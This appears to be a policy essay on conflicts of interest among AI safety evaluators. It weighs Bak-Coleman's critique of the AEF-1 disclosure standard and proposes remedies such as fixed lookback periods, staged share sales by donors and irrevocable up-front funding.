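The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman first criticised the Forum's claim to independence in November 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if oil companies and their investors had a similar relationship with the groups that inspected them. He also applied METR's own test to the field: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

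People involved in the Forum responded by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complained that the standard, which has 19 pages and 39 references, almost entirely ignored existing research on conflicts of interest, and he listed its gaps. The table compares the main gaps with the wording of the standard and the later letter.

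| Source of pressure | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| A recent job, or an offer of one | No specific question, but the general duty to disclose may apply | Bars a job offer that depends on the findings |
| A competitor that controls the evaluator | Requires disclosure of an equity stake, but section 2.2 does not forbid control | Bars ownership or governance by any frontier AI company |
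| Shares given to a relative, such as a sister | No specific question, but the general duty may apply | General duty to disclose and reduce conflicts |
| A donor who owns AI shares | No specific question, but the general duty may apply | General duty to disclose and reduce conflicts |
| Fear of losing access next time | No specific question | Bars rewards that depend on findings, but proving a breach would be hard |

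He is right that item 5 covers only current work. For its study of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to item 5 although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. But METR did tell readers about the talks on its own disclosure page, which is his source. In another case, the checklist for a METR report that covered OpenAI omitted that a contributor had recently worked there. The general duty evidently leaves too much to the evaluator's discretion. Medical and scientific journals solve this by setting a fixed period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and one sentence could add that rule to AEF-1.

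Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors also matches the text. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. A small investment does not amount to control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if a rival did control an assessor, disclosure alone would be a weak remedy, and the Forum's letter already contains a stronger one.

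The gap concerning donors is harder to close. Section 2.2 applies only to the company under test, so it doesn't cover a foundation that owns some of that company's shares. One could argue that the general duty in section 2.4 does. It would be better to ask directly whether, for instance, any donor who provides more than 5% of an evaluator's budget has a significant holding in the tested company or a competitor. The evaluator might not know the answer, and foundations with private investments may not want to give it. Readers can learn little from the public record, as Good Ventures' tax filing shows.

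No checklist can deal with evaluators' fear of losing access, because a company can invite a different evaluator next year without threatening anyone. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators working without uniform rules in a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies. A contract for several years of access, signed before the first evaluation, would help more than another line on a disclosure form, and a legal right of access would help even more.

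### Selling the shares

The shared name made it obvious that the Wellcome Trust owned Wellcome, but public knowledge of the ownership did not make the Trust any less dependent on sales of the company's drugs. The trustees reduced that dependence by selling company shares on three occasions, the last of them nine years after the first and 59 years after the Trust began.

Disclosure lets a reader discount a finding that suits a sponsor. But it is much less useful when only one evaluator can get access, because a sceptical reader has no second study to consult. Some medical bodies go beyond disclosure for this reason. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let experts discuss, but not vote on, recommendations that affect companies they have ties to. An evaluator can likewise take a person with a conflict of interest off a project, but it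 cannot give up its largest donor as easily.

Safety donors could follow the Trust's example and sell their shares faster than it did. A stock-market listing lets owners sell, although companies usually bar insiders from selling for about six months afterwards. A foundation could announce a fixed timetable, such as selling an eighth of its AI shares every quarter for two years, and have an outside manager carry it out. Fixed dates would stop the foundation from delaying sales in the hope of good news. They would also reassure grantees that the foundation was not timing sales around their reports, so a critical report could not upset its plans.

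The trustees' experience in 1986 shows why a donor might refuse to sell early. If Anthropic's shares rose as Wellcome's did, an early sale would give up several times as much money for future research. A donor who expects AI companies to become far more valuable, and safety research to need the money most then, has a serious argument for waiting. But the longer the donor waits, the larger the single holding may become, and the more the grants will depend on the company that the grantees are examining.

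While a donor still holds AI shares, they can protect an evaluator by paying early. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support for independent assessments unpredictable. Suppose an evaluator needs $20 million a year. If a donor promises that sum annually for five years, they can reconsider after each report, and may have to if AI shares collapse. Paying $100 million irrevocably at the start removes both risks, and the evaluator could then invest the money in something other than technology shares.
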